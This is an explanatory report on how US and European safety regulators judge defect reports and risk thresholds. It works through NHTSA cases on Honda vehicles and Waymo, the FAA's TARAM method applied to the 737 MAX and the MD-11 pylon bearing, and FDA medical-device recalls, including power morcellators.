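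When NHTSA closed the case in May 2026, it had six complaints from owners and 224 reports from Honda. Removing duplicates left 226, or about one for every 98 cars. Counting only the owners' complaints would have underestimated the fault's frequency by a factor of 38. The reports included one crash and no injuries.

Honda found that a chemical left in a hose could contaminate the brake fluid and make a seal swell, letting fluid leak past it when the driver pressed the pedal. Honda recalled the cars, so NHTSA's *Loss of braking force* (2026) gives the recall as the reason for closing the investigation, without judging the risk to be low. Honda received its first complaint about the problem in December 2015 and began to investigate in October 2021, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V859*. A notice to dealers by Blank (2025), *Stop Sale/Safety Recall*, dates the recall to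 December 11, 2025, seven weeks after NHTSA opened its case. The agency's closing resume gives April 8, 2026, which may be the date of an amended filing.

The brake fault had caused one crash and Summon had caused 97, with no known injuries from either. The brake fault still led to a recall because losing the brakes on the road can kill, while the typical Summon crash happens at walking pace. Honda, rather than NHTSA, decided to issue the recall.

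The two Odyssey cases concern airbags that go off without a crash. In the newer minivans, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Deployment of Side Air Bags* (2026) records 170 incidents, 33 of them with injuries, and no crashes. Honda traced the problem to the airbag control unit, which could mistake a pothole or a speed bump for a side impact. Honda had looked at the same issue in October 2021 and found "no safety concerns", according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V227* (2026). After NHTSA opened its investigation, Honda studied the potential for "material injury", analyzed more market data, and decided in April 2026 that the fault was a safety defect. Honda probably changed its position largely because it came to see the fault as more severe, though it may also have received more reports since 2021.

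A member of the public then petitioned NHTSA to investigate the 2011–2017 models. The agency opened a review in July with *Inadvertent Deployment of Air Bags* (2026), which lists one incident, with an injury, and notes that the petitioner had cited ten complaints. It closed the petition in September. Reuters' *US auto regulator closes airbag defect petition in about 807,000 Honda Odyssey* (2026) reports that NHTSA found no clear pattern or common factor among the incidents and knew of no crashes or severe injuries.

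The lack of a pattern is a good reason to close an investigation. In its matrix, NHTSA counts incidents together only if they appear to involve a similar part failing in a similar way, under similar conditions and with a similar consequence. Ten unrelated failures in 806,963 aging minivans would not amount to a defect.

The low complaint count is a weaker reason. Ten complaints come to 1.2 per 100,000 vehicles, against 8.8 per 100,000 for the newer Odysseys, even though the older ones have had more years to fail. But if Honda had as many additional reports per complaint for the older models as it did for the newer ones, the total would be about 44 reports, or 5 per 100,000 vehicles. With the Acura ratio, it would be about 377, or 47 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate that preceded the recall of the newer models. Reuters says NHTSA reviewed complaints and "other reports", which may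 or may not include Honda's warranty claims. A single request for those claims could settle whether the older models' rate is really low.

In the Ridgeline case, NHTSA used tests to make up for a short record of use. Honda had recalled the pickups in 2022 over failures of the rear-view camera's wiring, and some repaired trucks later had camera failures too. When the agency began its engineering analysis in February 2025, Honda knew of 14 reports of these failures. NHTSA warned that other replacement parts might not yet have worn enough to fail, so a low count could not rule out later failures.

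NHTSA's test center surveyed owners, inspected some of the trucks and ran durability tests on the wiring. AsiaOne's *US closes rear-view camera probe into more than 129,000 Honda vehicles* (2026) reports that the center found no camera failures caused by damage to the wiring and did not expect the part to fail within a reasonable vehicle lifespan. Most of the reports NHTSA had received involved other faults. NHTSA closed the case on September 22, 2026. The evidence is some of the strongest for any 2026 closure without a recall, because the tests addressed investigators' concern about future wear.

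### One struck child

NHTSA sometimes opens a case on a single incident. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Five days later, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

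One incident in 3,067 vehicles is about 33 per 100,000, more than five times the Summon rate, but the comparison means very little. With only one incident, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 155 per 100,000, and a robotaxi drives far more miles than a private car.

The injury was minor, so this single incident is green on the matrix if it falls in the lowest frequency level. But a car that hits a child can kill, and the child had no warning. Rated by the injury that could have happened, the incident would be at least yellow. NHTSA evidently gave weight to that possibility.

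In its defense, Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The Robot Report noted that this comparison is difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. If the comparison is right, the software reacted very well once the child appeared.

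It would not settle NHTSA's main question of whether the car should have been more cautious beforehand. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Investigators are examining how Waymo's software is designed to behave around schools at the start and end of the day, whether it keeps to posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating the same crash and notes that a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

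A single incident can be enough to raise these questions because all the cars run the same driving software. If the software drives too fast on a street full of children outside a school in Santa Monica, it probably drives too fast outside other schools. Investigators can check this from the software's design, speed records and tests, without waiting for a car to hit another child.

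## Aircraft: calculating risk to the fleet and to each passenger

The FAA publishes its limits for unacceptable risk from aircraft faults, while NHTSA does not publish the failure rates at which a vehicle fault becomes unacceptable. Since 2011, FAA engineers have had a formula for forecasting how many fatal crashes a fault will cause and a table of limits to compare with the forecast. This method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), covers airliners, cargo jets and business jets. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress ordered a review of TARAM from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. Much of what outsiders know about the method comes from the resulting report, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

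### The formula

A case can start with an accident, a faulty batch of parts or a crack that a mechanic finds. FAA engineers first judge, without numbers, whether the danger is urgent. If it is, the agency acts at once and does the full analysis later. If not, an engineer traces the chain of events that could lead from the fault to a disaster and calculates:

fleet risk = expected occurrences × chance that an occurrence ends badly × severity

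Expected occurrences are the number of times the fault will appear in all the affected aircraft over the rest of their service lives if nobody fixes it. The engineer multiplies the failure rate by the remaining flight hours, or uses a rate that rises with age if the part wears out. Severity is the share of people aboard who would die, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half a fatal event.

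Suppose a fuel valve sticks twice in every million flight hours. The fleet has 200 aircraft, and each will fly 3,000 hours a year for another ten years, or 6 million hours in all, so the engineer expects 12 stuck valves. If one in 400 leads to a crash, and such a crash kills half the people aboard, fleet risk is 12 × 1/400 × 1/2 = 0.015. This is below the FAA's limit of 0.02 for passenger fleets. If one in 200 leads to a crash instead, fleet risk is 0.03, which exceeds the limit.

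The engineer cannot tell from the fleet's own record which figure is right. By the rule of three, it would take 600 stuck valves without a crash to rule out a one-in-200 chance that a stuck valve causes a crash, and this fleet will have about 12 in its lifetime. The National Academies committee found that FAA engineers mostly rely on judgement when they lack data on this chance.

TARAM also measures individual risk, the chance per flight hour that one person is fatally injured. The engineer multiplies the failure rate by the same chance of a crash and the same severity but leaves out the fleet's remaining hours. For the valve, if one failure in 400 causes a crash, individual risk is 2.5 in a billion per flight hour.

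### The limits

| Measure | Period | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk, in fatal events | Rest of the fleet's life, with no fix | 0.02 for mainly passenger fleets, 0.04 for others |
| Individual risk | Rest of the fleet's life, with no fix | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| Fleet risk, in deaths | Until every aircraft has the fix | 3 |
| Individual risk at which urgent action may be necessary | Until every aircraft has the fix | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour |
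| Individual risk at which the aircraft is not airworthy | Any period | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |

A risk above either limit in the first two rows suggests that the FAA should order a fix. The other rows govern how long airlines may keep flying while they make the fix. For that period the engineer counts deaths instead of fatal events. In the valve example, with a crash chance of one in 200 and 150 people on each aircraft, the expected number of deaths is 0.45 a year, so it would take more than six years to reach the limit of three. The engineer also calculates the deaths expected in the next 90 days. That figure has no limit, and the FAA uses it to rank the case against others.

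For an aircraft with 150 people aboard, three deaths are equivalent to 0.02 crashes with no survivors. The FAA therefore tolerates about as much risk during a repair program as over the whole remaining life of a fleet left unrepaired. The agency's handbook describes three deaths as a maximum, not a target.

The limits are based on experience. The limit on individual risk is ten times the average risk of fatal injury on US transport aircraft, which is about 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Using its accident rates from 2002 to 2006, the FAA found that the limits agreed well with decisions its offices had already been making, though this does not show that those decisions were right.

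### Why small fleets need a separate test

Suppose an airline has 20 old aircraft, each with five years left at 1,000 hours a year, for a total of 100,000 hours. A fault would cause a crash with no survivors 1.5 times in every 10 million hours. Fleet risk is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 100,000 = 0.015, which is under 0.02. Individual risk is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is over 10⁻⁷, so the fault fails the second test.

The aircraft pass the fleet-risk test only because they have few flights left. If the airline retired them two years earlier, fleet risk would fall to 0.009, but a passenger boarding tomorrow would face the same risk as before. This one fault exposes that passenger to about 15 times the average risk from all causes. Regulators also test individual risk so that they don't accept a risk this high just because few people are exposed to it.

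For a large fleet, the fleet test is stricter than the individual test. If an airliner fleet has 40 million flight hours remaining, a fault exactly at the individual limit could cause four fatal crashes. The fault would have to be 200 times rarer to pass the fleet test. The two tests are equally strict when the fleet has 200,000 hours remaining.

### Who decides

An FAA panel called the Corrective Action Review Board considers the figures and decides whether the aircraft has an unsafe condition, the legal test for an airworthiness directive. If it finds one, it can choose an emergency directive, a directive that takes effect before the public can comment, or a proposal that the public comments on first. It can also find no unsafe condition and issue no directive, which is the closest aviation comes to closing a case as low risk.

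The board does not have to follow the numbers. The FAA's Seattle office, which oversees Boeing aircraft in production, has a manual that adds criteria such as lessons from past accidents and danger to maintenance workers. A condition is unsafe, whatever the TARAM result, if one foreseeable failure or several failures with a shared cause could bring down an aircraft. An engineer can also argue that a condition is unsafe on grounds the manual does not list, as long as the reasons are in writing. Only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft type, and TARAM has no threshold for doing so.

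An FAA manager testified in May 2026 that Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 safety reports a year and that about half of them describe potential safety issues. Between 50 and 100 lead to directives, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). At least 95 percent of the potential safety issues therefore end without a directive, and many presumably never reach the board.

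The European Union Aviation Safety Agency puts more weight on the individual aircraft. Its guidance on correcting defects bases the time allowed for a fix directly on the estimated chance of a catastrophe. If that chance is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the guidance allows an average of about 1,500 flight hours, which is about six months for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. If the chance is 10⁻⁶, it allows about 150 flight hours, or about 18 days for the same aircraft. This schedule protects each passenger equally well in a small fleet and a large one, but the expected number of deaths before the fix is higher in a large fleet.

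### The forecast for the 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive with instructions for pilots on countering the fault, and Boeing began work on new software.

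In December, an FAA assessment using TARAM forecast 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. A U.S. House committee made the figures public a year later. The forecast was about 770 times the limit of 0.02, so closing the case was not an option. The FAA still let airlines keep flying, because it used the same kind of estimate to judge the risk tolerable until the new software was ready.

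On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other regulators had.

A forecast of 15.4 crashes over a service life of about 40 years works out to about one every two and a half years, or 913 days. The two accidents were 132 days apart. At the forecast rate, the chance of at least one crash within 132 days is 1 − e^(−132/913), or between 13 and 14 percent, so a second crash that soon was unlucky but not remarkable.

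That calculation makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it spreads the crashes evenly over the years. The FAA assumed the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying in early 2019. If the fleet was then a tenth of its average lifetime size, the chance falls to about 1.4 percent. The airlines may have been very unlucky, but it is much more likely that the FAA had underestimated the risk.

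The interim limits would not have exposed the error. With a tenth of the fleet flying and about 190 people on each aircraft, the forecast implies about 2.7 deaths in those 132 days, just under the limit of three. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 75,000 hours in its life, the forecast implies an individual risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below every individual limit in the FAA's table. These rough figures suggest that a better estimate of how often the fault would cause a crash would have mattered more than stricter limits.

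That estimate depended on how pilots would respond in the first moments after the software activated, with several warnings sounding at once. The National Academies found that TARAM has no way to assess how reliably flight crews respond in a particular situation. The nuclear industry and NASA have used formal methods to do this for years, although many of those methods work poorly in situations that change quickly.

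### What the National Academies found

The committee thought the basic formula was reasonable and mostly criticized its inputs and how the FAA uses the result.

TARAM produces a single figure, which the FAA compares with the limit without considering its uncertainty. Suppose the engineer in the valve example thinks the chance of a crash is about one in 400 but could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Fleet risk is then 0.015, with a range from 0.006 to 0.06, but the board sees only that 0.015 is within the limit. The National Academies committee recommended that the FAA treat a range that straddles the limit as a separate case and collect more data or give more weight to other protections, such as backup parts. Engineers sometimes vary one input to see how the result changes, but they choose which input and how far to vary it, and they do not vary several together.

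The committee also found no documented independent review of TARAM results or of the decisions based on them. It contrasted this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff evaluate their own reactor oversight every year and publish the results. Outside bodies have also examined that process. By 2022 the FAA had only one recognized TARAM expert, because the engineer who developed it had recently retired. The FAA had begun updating its guidance in 2015 but had not implemented any of the changes.

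The data also have gaps. The FAA draws many of its inputs from a shared system with 104 sources, but the system does not include worldwide operations, and requests can take months. Manufacturers and airlines have no explicit agreement to supply the data a TARAM engineer needs. For a type like the 737 MAX, which had both of its accidents abroad, the missing data could include the most important warnings.

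The committee made 13 recommendations, all due by the end of 2024. The FAA has kept TARAM, which the NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026) includes in its list of terms for a May 2026 hearing. Testimony at the hearing pointed to one stricter reporting rule. The agreement that governed Boeing's reports in 2007 let the company file a new failure under an old case, but similar failures now count as separate cases, which can prompt the FAA to look into them itself. This change matters for the accident that led to the hearing, though it may have nothing to do with the committee's work.

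### The MD-11 bearing

On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo jet lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. It rose about 30 feet and crashed in an industrial area, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997, designed the MD-11.

An MD-11's wing engine hangs from a structure called a pylon. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs side by side hold a bearing, which is a steel ball inside a steel ring. A bolt through the ball joins the pylon to the wing. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, published in January 2026, fatigue cracks had started at a groove on the inside of the ring and spread around its whole circumference. The ring had split in two, and both lugs had broken.

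Boeing had known since 2002 that these rings could break. In a February 2011 service letter, it told airlines about four failures on three aircraft and said it had concluded that a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". The FAA issued no directive, and there is no sign that it opened its own case, so Boeing's conclusion in effect closed the matter.

In TARAM's terms, Boeing had put the chance that a broken ring would lead to a bad outcome at about zero, which made the estimated risk about zero however many rings broke. Four failures without the loss of an engine were too few to support an estimate of about zero. By the exact version of the rule of three, they leave a 95 percent upper bound of about 53 percent on the chance that a broken ring leads to the loss of an engine.

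More failures of the same kind would hardly have helped show that the risk was low. If Boeing had expected five more rings to break over the remaining life of the fleet, the chance that a broken ring caused a fatal crash would have had to be below one in 125 to stay under the limit of 0.04 for fleets that mainly carry cargo. Showing that from experience would take about 375 broken rings without a crash.

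Even the 53 percent assumes that future broken rings would be like the four in the letter. Inspectors found those four because pieces of the ring stuck out beyond the lugs. In each case the engine had stayed attached until the inspection, but the four cases give no information about a ring that stays broken for years.

### Why Boeing expected the engine to stay on

Boeing relied on engineering analysis instead of the count. In 2007 its safety review board considered an aircraft with a broken ring and a cracked lug. According to Aviation Week, the board reasoned that the crack would hardly grow, that the other lug would hold if one failed, and that mechanics inspected the area every 30 months. It concluded that the failure was "not a safety issue".

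A backup gives much less protection if one cause can damage both it and the main part. Suppose each lug has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking. If the lugs break independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But if the second breaks half the time once the first has broken, the chance is one in 2,000, or 500 times higher. A broken ring shifts the load on both lugs, and when one lug breaks the other has to carry the whole load.

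Boeing knew of five cases by early 2009, and in at least three of them the damage had already spread from the bearing to a lug, the next part toward the engine. The front lug was bent in the 2002 case, and a lug was cracked on the 2007 aircraft. Another aircraft, reported within nine months of a 2008 service letter, had a deformed lug. Neither the 2008 letter nor the 2011 letter mentioned damage to the lugs.

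These cases were better evidence than the absence of engine losses, because an investigator can count how often the intermediate steps happen even when nobody has yet seen the disaster they could lead to. Here the rate was three in five.

### Reports that never came together

Aviation Week reports that the NTSB found ten earlier failures of the bearing. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA of four. Two of the ten were reported to both, and one was reported to neither.

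The overlap between the reports to the FAA and those to Boeing gives a rough estimate of the total number of failures. Two of the four failures reported to the FAA had also been reported to Boeing, so Boeing seems to have been hearing about half of them. If its seven reports were half, there had been about 14 failures. The numbers are very small, and the estimate assumes that reporting a failure to one did not affect the chance of its being reported to the other. Still, after the crash UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken rings on three, which brings the known total to 13, not counting the ring on the aircraft that crashed. This also suggests that the existing inspections were missing broken rings.

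Boeing could search the FAA's service difficulty reports but did not routinely check them for trends because it doubted the quality of the data, according to Air Data News' *NTSB questions why earlier MD-11 pylon failures did not prevent fatal UPS*. Boeing also no longer has its analysis of the 2002 case. Scott Hirsch, a Boeing director, testified that he could not explain how his predecessors had decided which failures to report formally to the FAA, and that all of the failures would qualify for formal reporting today.

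Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that the cracked lug of 2007 never entered the process Boeing and the FAA used to share safety cases. She said the decision "might very well have been different" with that information.

### A longer wait between inspections

In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to relax the inspection schedule for 104 structural parts of the MD-11, including the lugs. Airlines had to make the first advanced inspection of these parts after 19,900 cycles (a cycle is one takeoff and landing). Boeing proposed raising this to 29,260, based on a fatigue-life calculation from the aircraft's original certification, and the FAA agreed.

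AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, a guest post by the safety engineer Teresa Konopka, lists five bearing failures before the request, at 6,058, 8,515, 8,663, 11,172 and 13,650 cycles. All five happened well before the old threshold, let alone the new one. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the hearing that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures".

The change probably affected the aircraft that crashed. Its next detailed inspection was about 7,000 flights away, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026). That puts the aircraft past 19,900 cycles, so its lugs should already have had an advanced inspection under the old schedule. Investigators had not established when the cracks formed, so it is unclear whether that inspection would have found them.

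### The warning from the DC-10

The MD-11 was developed from the older DC-10, which had trouble with the same bearing. McDonnell Douglas' *DC-10 Service Bulletin 54-48* (1980) records that seven airlines had reported eleven cracked bearings, on aircraft with 1,500 to 8,000 flight hours. The company warned that flying with a cracked bearing could damage the structure that attaches the pylon to the wing. It recommended that airlines fit a redesigned bearing at their convenience. An earlier version of the bulletin had made the change optional.

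Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told the Associated Press that a 1980 bulletin had described failures of the ring as a "safety of flight condition", and that he was surprised Boeing had not described them that way in 2011. Bulletin 54-48 does not contain that phrase, so he may have meant a different bulletin. The remedy in 54-48 was a thicker and tougher ball, while the MD-11 failures began in the ring around the ball. But 54-48 does show that the manufacturer had connected a cracked bearing with damage to the surrounding structure 31 years before Boeing's 2011 letter.

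McDonnell Douglas estimated that replacing the bearings would take 130 hours of labor per aircraft, not counting engine removal. At that rate, all 26 UPS aircraft would have needed about 3,400 hours. A regulator that orders extra inspections also has to count the accidents that the inspections might cause. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine on takeoff from Chicago, and 273 people died. Maintenance workers had damaged the pylon by using a forklift to put the engine back. Guzzetti said the airline had removed the engine to inspect this same bearing.

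### After the crash

The FAA acted after one accident, which was enough to meet the legal test, while the cause was still under investigation (FAA, 2025). Within ten days it had prohibited MD-11 flights until operators inspected and repaired the aircraft by a method it approved. It then extended the ban to related models with a similar pylon.

Much of the NTSB's hearing on May 19 and 20, 2026, concerned the two service letters. Manufacturers usually send such letters for information and use service bulletins for more serious matters. UPS had reviewed both letters and decided to do nothing. One mechanic at the company that maintained the aircraft told investigators that he had never heard of the 2011 letter (Claims Journal, *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect*, 2026).

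In documents the NTSB released on July 1, UPS argued that it had relied on Boeing's safety assurance. It said Boeing added an improved inspection to the maintenance manual but never to the approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory. The maintenance company pointed out that Boeing had called the existing inspections sufficient and recommended changing them in the same letter. Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the danger, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026).

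In May 2026 the FAA allowed MD-11s to fly again if they had the redesigned bearing, which has no groove, and were inspected more often. FedEx has returned its MD-11s to service, while UPS has retired its own. As of July, the NTSB's final report, which will give the probable cause, was not expected before late 2026 or early 2027.

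## Medical devices: judging reports against benefit

Taking a medical device out of use can also harm patients, so the FDA weighs the risk from a suspected defect against the good the device does. It often has worse incident data than car or aircraft regulators have. Airlines could park their MD-11s while engineers worked on the bearing, but doctors cannot do the same with a faulty wire that runs into a patient's heart, because pulling it out can kill the patient. The device may also be the only good treatment the patient has.

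### From a report to a recall

A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. The FDA publishes redacted reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the database's contents were to become available in a new Adverse Event Monitoring System in 2026.

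FDA officials say they receive and review 2 million to 4 million reports a year, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit of the agency's oversight. The reports cover more than 190,000 kinds of device. Staff look for signals in these reports, medical journals, factory inspections and calls from doctors. If a signal looks serious, the FDA can set up a signal review team to collect the evidence and recommend what to do.

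The FDA classifies each recall after doing a health hazard evaluation, and the manufacturer usually does its own. A recall can involve removing a device or correcting it, for example with a software update or a new warning label.

| Class | Risk from using the device | Recalls, fiscal years 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 350 (9 percent) |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 3,468 (88 percent) |
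| III | Harm unlikely | 116 (3 percent) |

Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96 percent of these recalls. The FDA ordered none of them, and it last used its power to do so in 1992.

### A health hazard evaluation, step by step

Suppose a hospital infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a vein at a set rate, sometimes shows a full battery when the battery is nearly empty, then stops without an alarm. Hospitals own 12,000 of these pumps and use each about 150 days a year. In 18 months the manufacturer has received 40 reports of sudden stops. An evaluator works through the six factors in the regulation.

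| Factor | Finding |
|---|---|
| Injuries so far | Two patients needed treatment for low blood pressure, and nobody died |
| Conditions that expose people | Running on battery, mostly while staff move patients between wards |
| Groups at risk | Most patients are receiving fluids or antibiotics, but on 5 percent of days the pump delivers drugs that hold up blood pressure |
| Seriousness | A late antibiotic does little harm, while a few minutes without blood pressure support can kill |
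| Likelihood | 40 stops in 2.7 million days of use, or about 15 per million days |
| Consequences over time | A fall in blood pressure within minutes, and possibly lasting organ damage |

If hospitals report only one stop in ten, the true rate is about 150 per million days. The pumps would then have stopped about 20 times during blood pressure treatment. If one in ten of those stops causes serious harm, the evaluator should expect about two serious injuries in 18 months.

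That is less than one serious injury per million days of use, so the evaluator could call the chance remote and propose Class II. But patients on blood pressure drugs face 20 times the average risk, and if the pump stops during their treatment, they have a one in ten chance of serious harm. An evaluator who focuses on them could reasonably propose Class I. The regulation gives no cutoff, so the choice depends on whose risk the evaluator puts first.

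Neither class determines the remedy. Telling hospitals to keep the pump plugged in for patients on blood pressure drugs would remove most of the danger within days. Withdrawing 12,000 pumps could leave some patients without a pump.

### Weighing the benefit

*Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) guides FDA staff in making such decisions. To judge benefit, they consider how much a device helps, how many patients it helps, for how long, and whether another treatment could replace it. For risk, they consider how severe and likely the harm is, how many faulty devices are in circulation, and whether a user could spot the fault in time. They also consider how uncertain the evidence is, what patients would prefer, and how well the company has dealt with earlier problems. The guidance is not binding and does not assign weights to these factors.

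Its examples are hypothetical or simplified. In one, surgeons have implanted 3,000 coated devices that cut the risk of blood clots by more than 80 percent. Three have malfunctioned, causing blood loss but no serious injury. The company proposes to warn surgeons and leave the device on sale. The FDA agrees and classifies the recall as Class II.

The incident data in this example are weak because, by the rule of three, the rate of serious injury could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 implants with none. The benefit justifies the decision. If even 1 percent of these patients would otherwise have had a dangerous clot, the device prevents about eight clots per 1,000 patients, compared with at most one serious injury. No comparable treatment exists, and a removal would cancel hundreds of operations.

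In another example, some batches of a home pregnancy test give too many false positives. The company withdraws them because drugstores sell plenty of other tests. This recall is also Class II, so one device can be withdrawn while another with a similar hazard rating stays in use.

Poor records can count against a company. In a third example, the maker of a cosmetic device has a backlog of unassessed complaints. The known risk is low, but the FDA sends a warning letter and investigates further, partly because it cannot tell how many injuries the backlog includes. NHTSA drew a similar conclusion from the gaps in Tesla's crash records.

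Under this approach, a company with a unique product can keep selling it with a fault that would force a product with alternatives off the market. That is defensible if the benefit is well established and patients know about the fault, but it gives the company a reason to overstate the benefit.

### Signals that nobody pursues

When FDA staff decide that a group of reports does not amount to a signal, they do not routinely publish anything like NHTSA's closing resume. The reports stay in MAUDE, and an outsider cannot tell whether staff found an innocent explanation for them or never connected them.

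Even for recalls, the FDA does not publish the factors behind its choice of class. Trade associations complained to GAO that they could not tell what the agency considers high risk. Officials replied that manufacturers can ask and staff will explain, which does not help patients or researchers. Since November 2024 the agency has run a pilot program of early alerts about potentially high-risk recalls, including one issued three business days after the recall began. The alerts do not cover signals that staff have dropped.

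### Why device failure rates are hard to know

Car investigators can usually find out how many vehicles are on the road and estimate how far they have traveled. A device manufacturer knows how many units it has sold but often not how many are still in use, because hospitals discard equipment and patients with implants die or change doctors.

Some harms appear years after the operation, when the patient and a new doctor might not connect them to the device. Illness can also hide a failure. If a man with heart disease dies suddenly, his family and doctors will probably blame his heart and might never test the device that was supposed to restart it.

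Manufacturers also fail to report problems they know about. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people and that its maker had not reported the burns. According to ProPublica, Philips received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before recalling them but did not report the complaints to the FDA. The agency has since received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines, though these reports do not establish that the machines caused the deaths.

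### Comparing shares of reports

Statisticians have a way to search for signals without knowing how many devices are in use. They compare the share of one device's reports that describe a particular problem with the share for similar devices. A common version is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database contains these reports about infusion pumps:

| | Sudden stops | Other problems | All reports |
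|---|---|---|---|
| Pump X | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other pumps | 120 | 3,880 | 4,000 |

Sudden stops make up 15 percent of the reports about pump X (30 of 200) and 3 percent of those about other pumps (120 of 4,000), so the ratio is 5. Analysts often look more closely when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three reports.

Pump X's high ratio does not show that it stops more often than other pumps. Suppose hospitals own 50,000 of pump X and 100,000 other pumps. Pump X then has 6 reported stops per 10,000 pumps, compared with 12 for the others. Pump X is more reliable, and its ratio is high only because it has so few other problems.

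The opposite error, missing a real problem, is more dangerous. If news stories about cracked screens bring in 2,000 more reports about pump X, sudden stops fall to 1.4 percent of its reports and the ratio drops to about 0.5. The pump stops as often as before, but the extra screen reports make the stops look less unusual. A device that fails unusually often in every way can also have a ratio of about 1 for each problem. Analysts can therefore use the ratio to choose what to examine, but not to close a case.

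### The European trend rule

The European Union requires manufacturers to look for trends themselves. Under Article 88 of its Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), they must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This applies if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable risks. Serious incidents must be reported individually. US rules focus on single events and have no equivalent requirement for manufacturers to report a rise in minor ones.

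The manufacturer compares the frequency of incidents with the frequency it predicted in its own technical documentation. It also chooses the statistical method and observation period in its surveillance plan. If it predicted that 2 percent of devices would fail each year, and the failure rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 percent, it does not have to report the increase.

An independent organization that certifies products, called a notified body, reviews the documentation for higher-risk devices. National authorities can also assess a trend report themselves and require action, but only after they receive it.

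The rule also assumes by default that nothing has changed, so a manufacturer that expects only one incident a quarter would usually miss a doubling in the rate. A regulator could reduce both problems by approving the baseline before sale and asking for the raw counts every quarter, whether or not they have risen significantly.

### Power morcellators

A power morcellator is a surgical tool with a spinning blade that cuts tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a short incision. Surgeons used it to treat fibroids, which are noncancerous growths in the uterus. If a growth that looked like a fibroid was really a cancer called a sarcoma, the blade could spread it through the abdomen and make the woman much less likely to survive.

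The FDA knew that morcellators could scatter tissue when it cleared the first one in 1991, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2017). Its officials considered the risk low because they believed hidden sarcomas were rare. Published estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 women with presumed fibroids. The makers of 12 of the 25 models the agency cleared recommended using a bag to contain tissue that might be cancerous, but this advice does not help when nobody suspects cancer.

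GAO found 30 articles from 1980 to 2012 that mentioned the risk of leaving or spreading tissue, most of them limited in scope. In one, doctors at a single hospital reviewed 1,091 operations and reported a sarcoma rate nine times the 1 in 10,000 that surgeons were quoting to patients, based on one case. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000, the hospital would have had a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one case, so the finding was weak evidence that the quoted rate was wrong. It was also not evidence that the risk was low, because the upper bound on the rate was about 1 in 230.

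The FDA received its first reports of morcellators spreading cancer in December 2013, about the same time as news stories about one patient, and formed a signal review team that month. In April 2014 it estimated that about 1 in 350 women having fibroid surgery had a hidden sarcoma, and it discouraged using morcellators for fibroids. In November it warned against using them in most of these women and recommended a boxed warning on the label.

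A rate of 1 in 350 means about 29 hidden sarcomas among 10,000 women, whereas some surgeons had been quoting a rate of 1 in 10,000. The FDA calculated its figure from nine studies found in a search of published and unpublished work from 1980 to 2011, so it could have made much the same estimate two years earlier, without waiting for a report of an injured patient.

Waiting for reports was a poor strategy for this device. When a woman's cancer spread, it looked like an aggressive cancer, and her surgeon might not blame the device. Hospitals also reported poorly. In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting selected hospitals, including five with known cases of such spread, and found significant violations of the reporting rules at those five.

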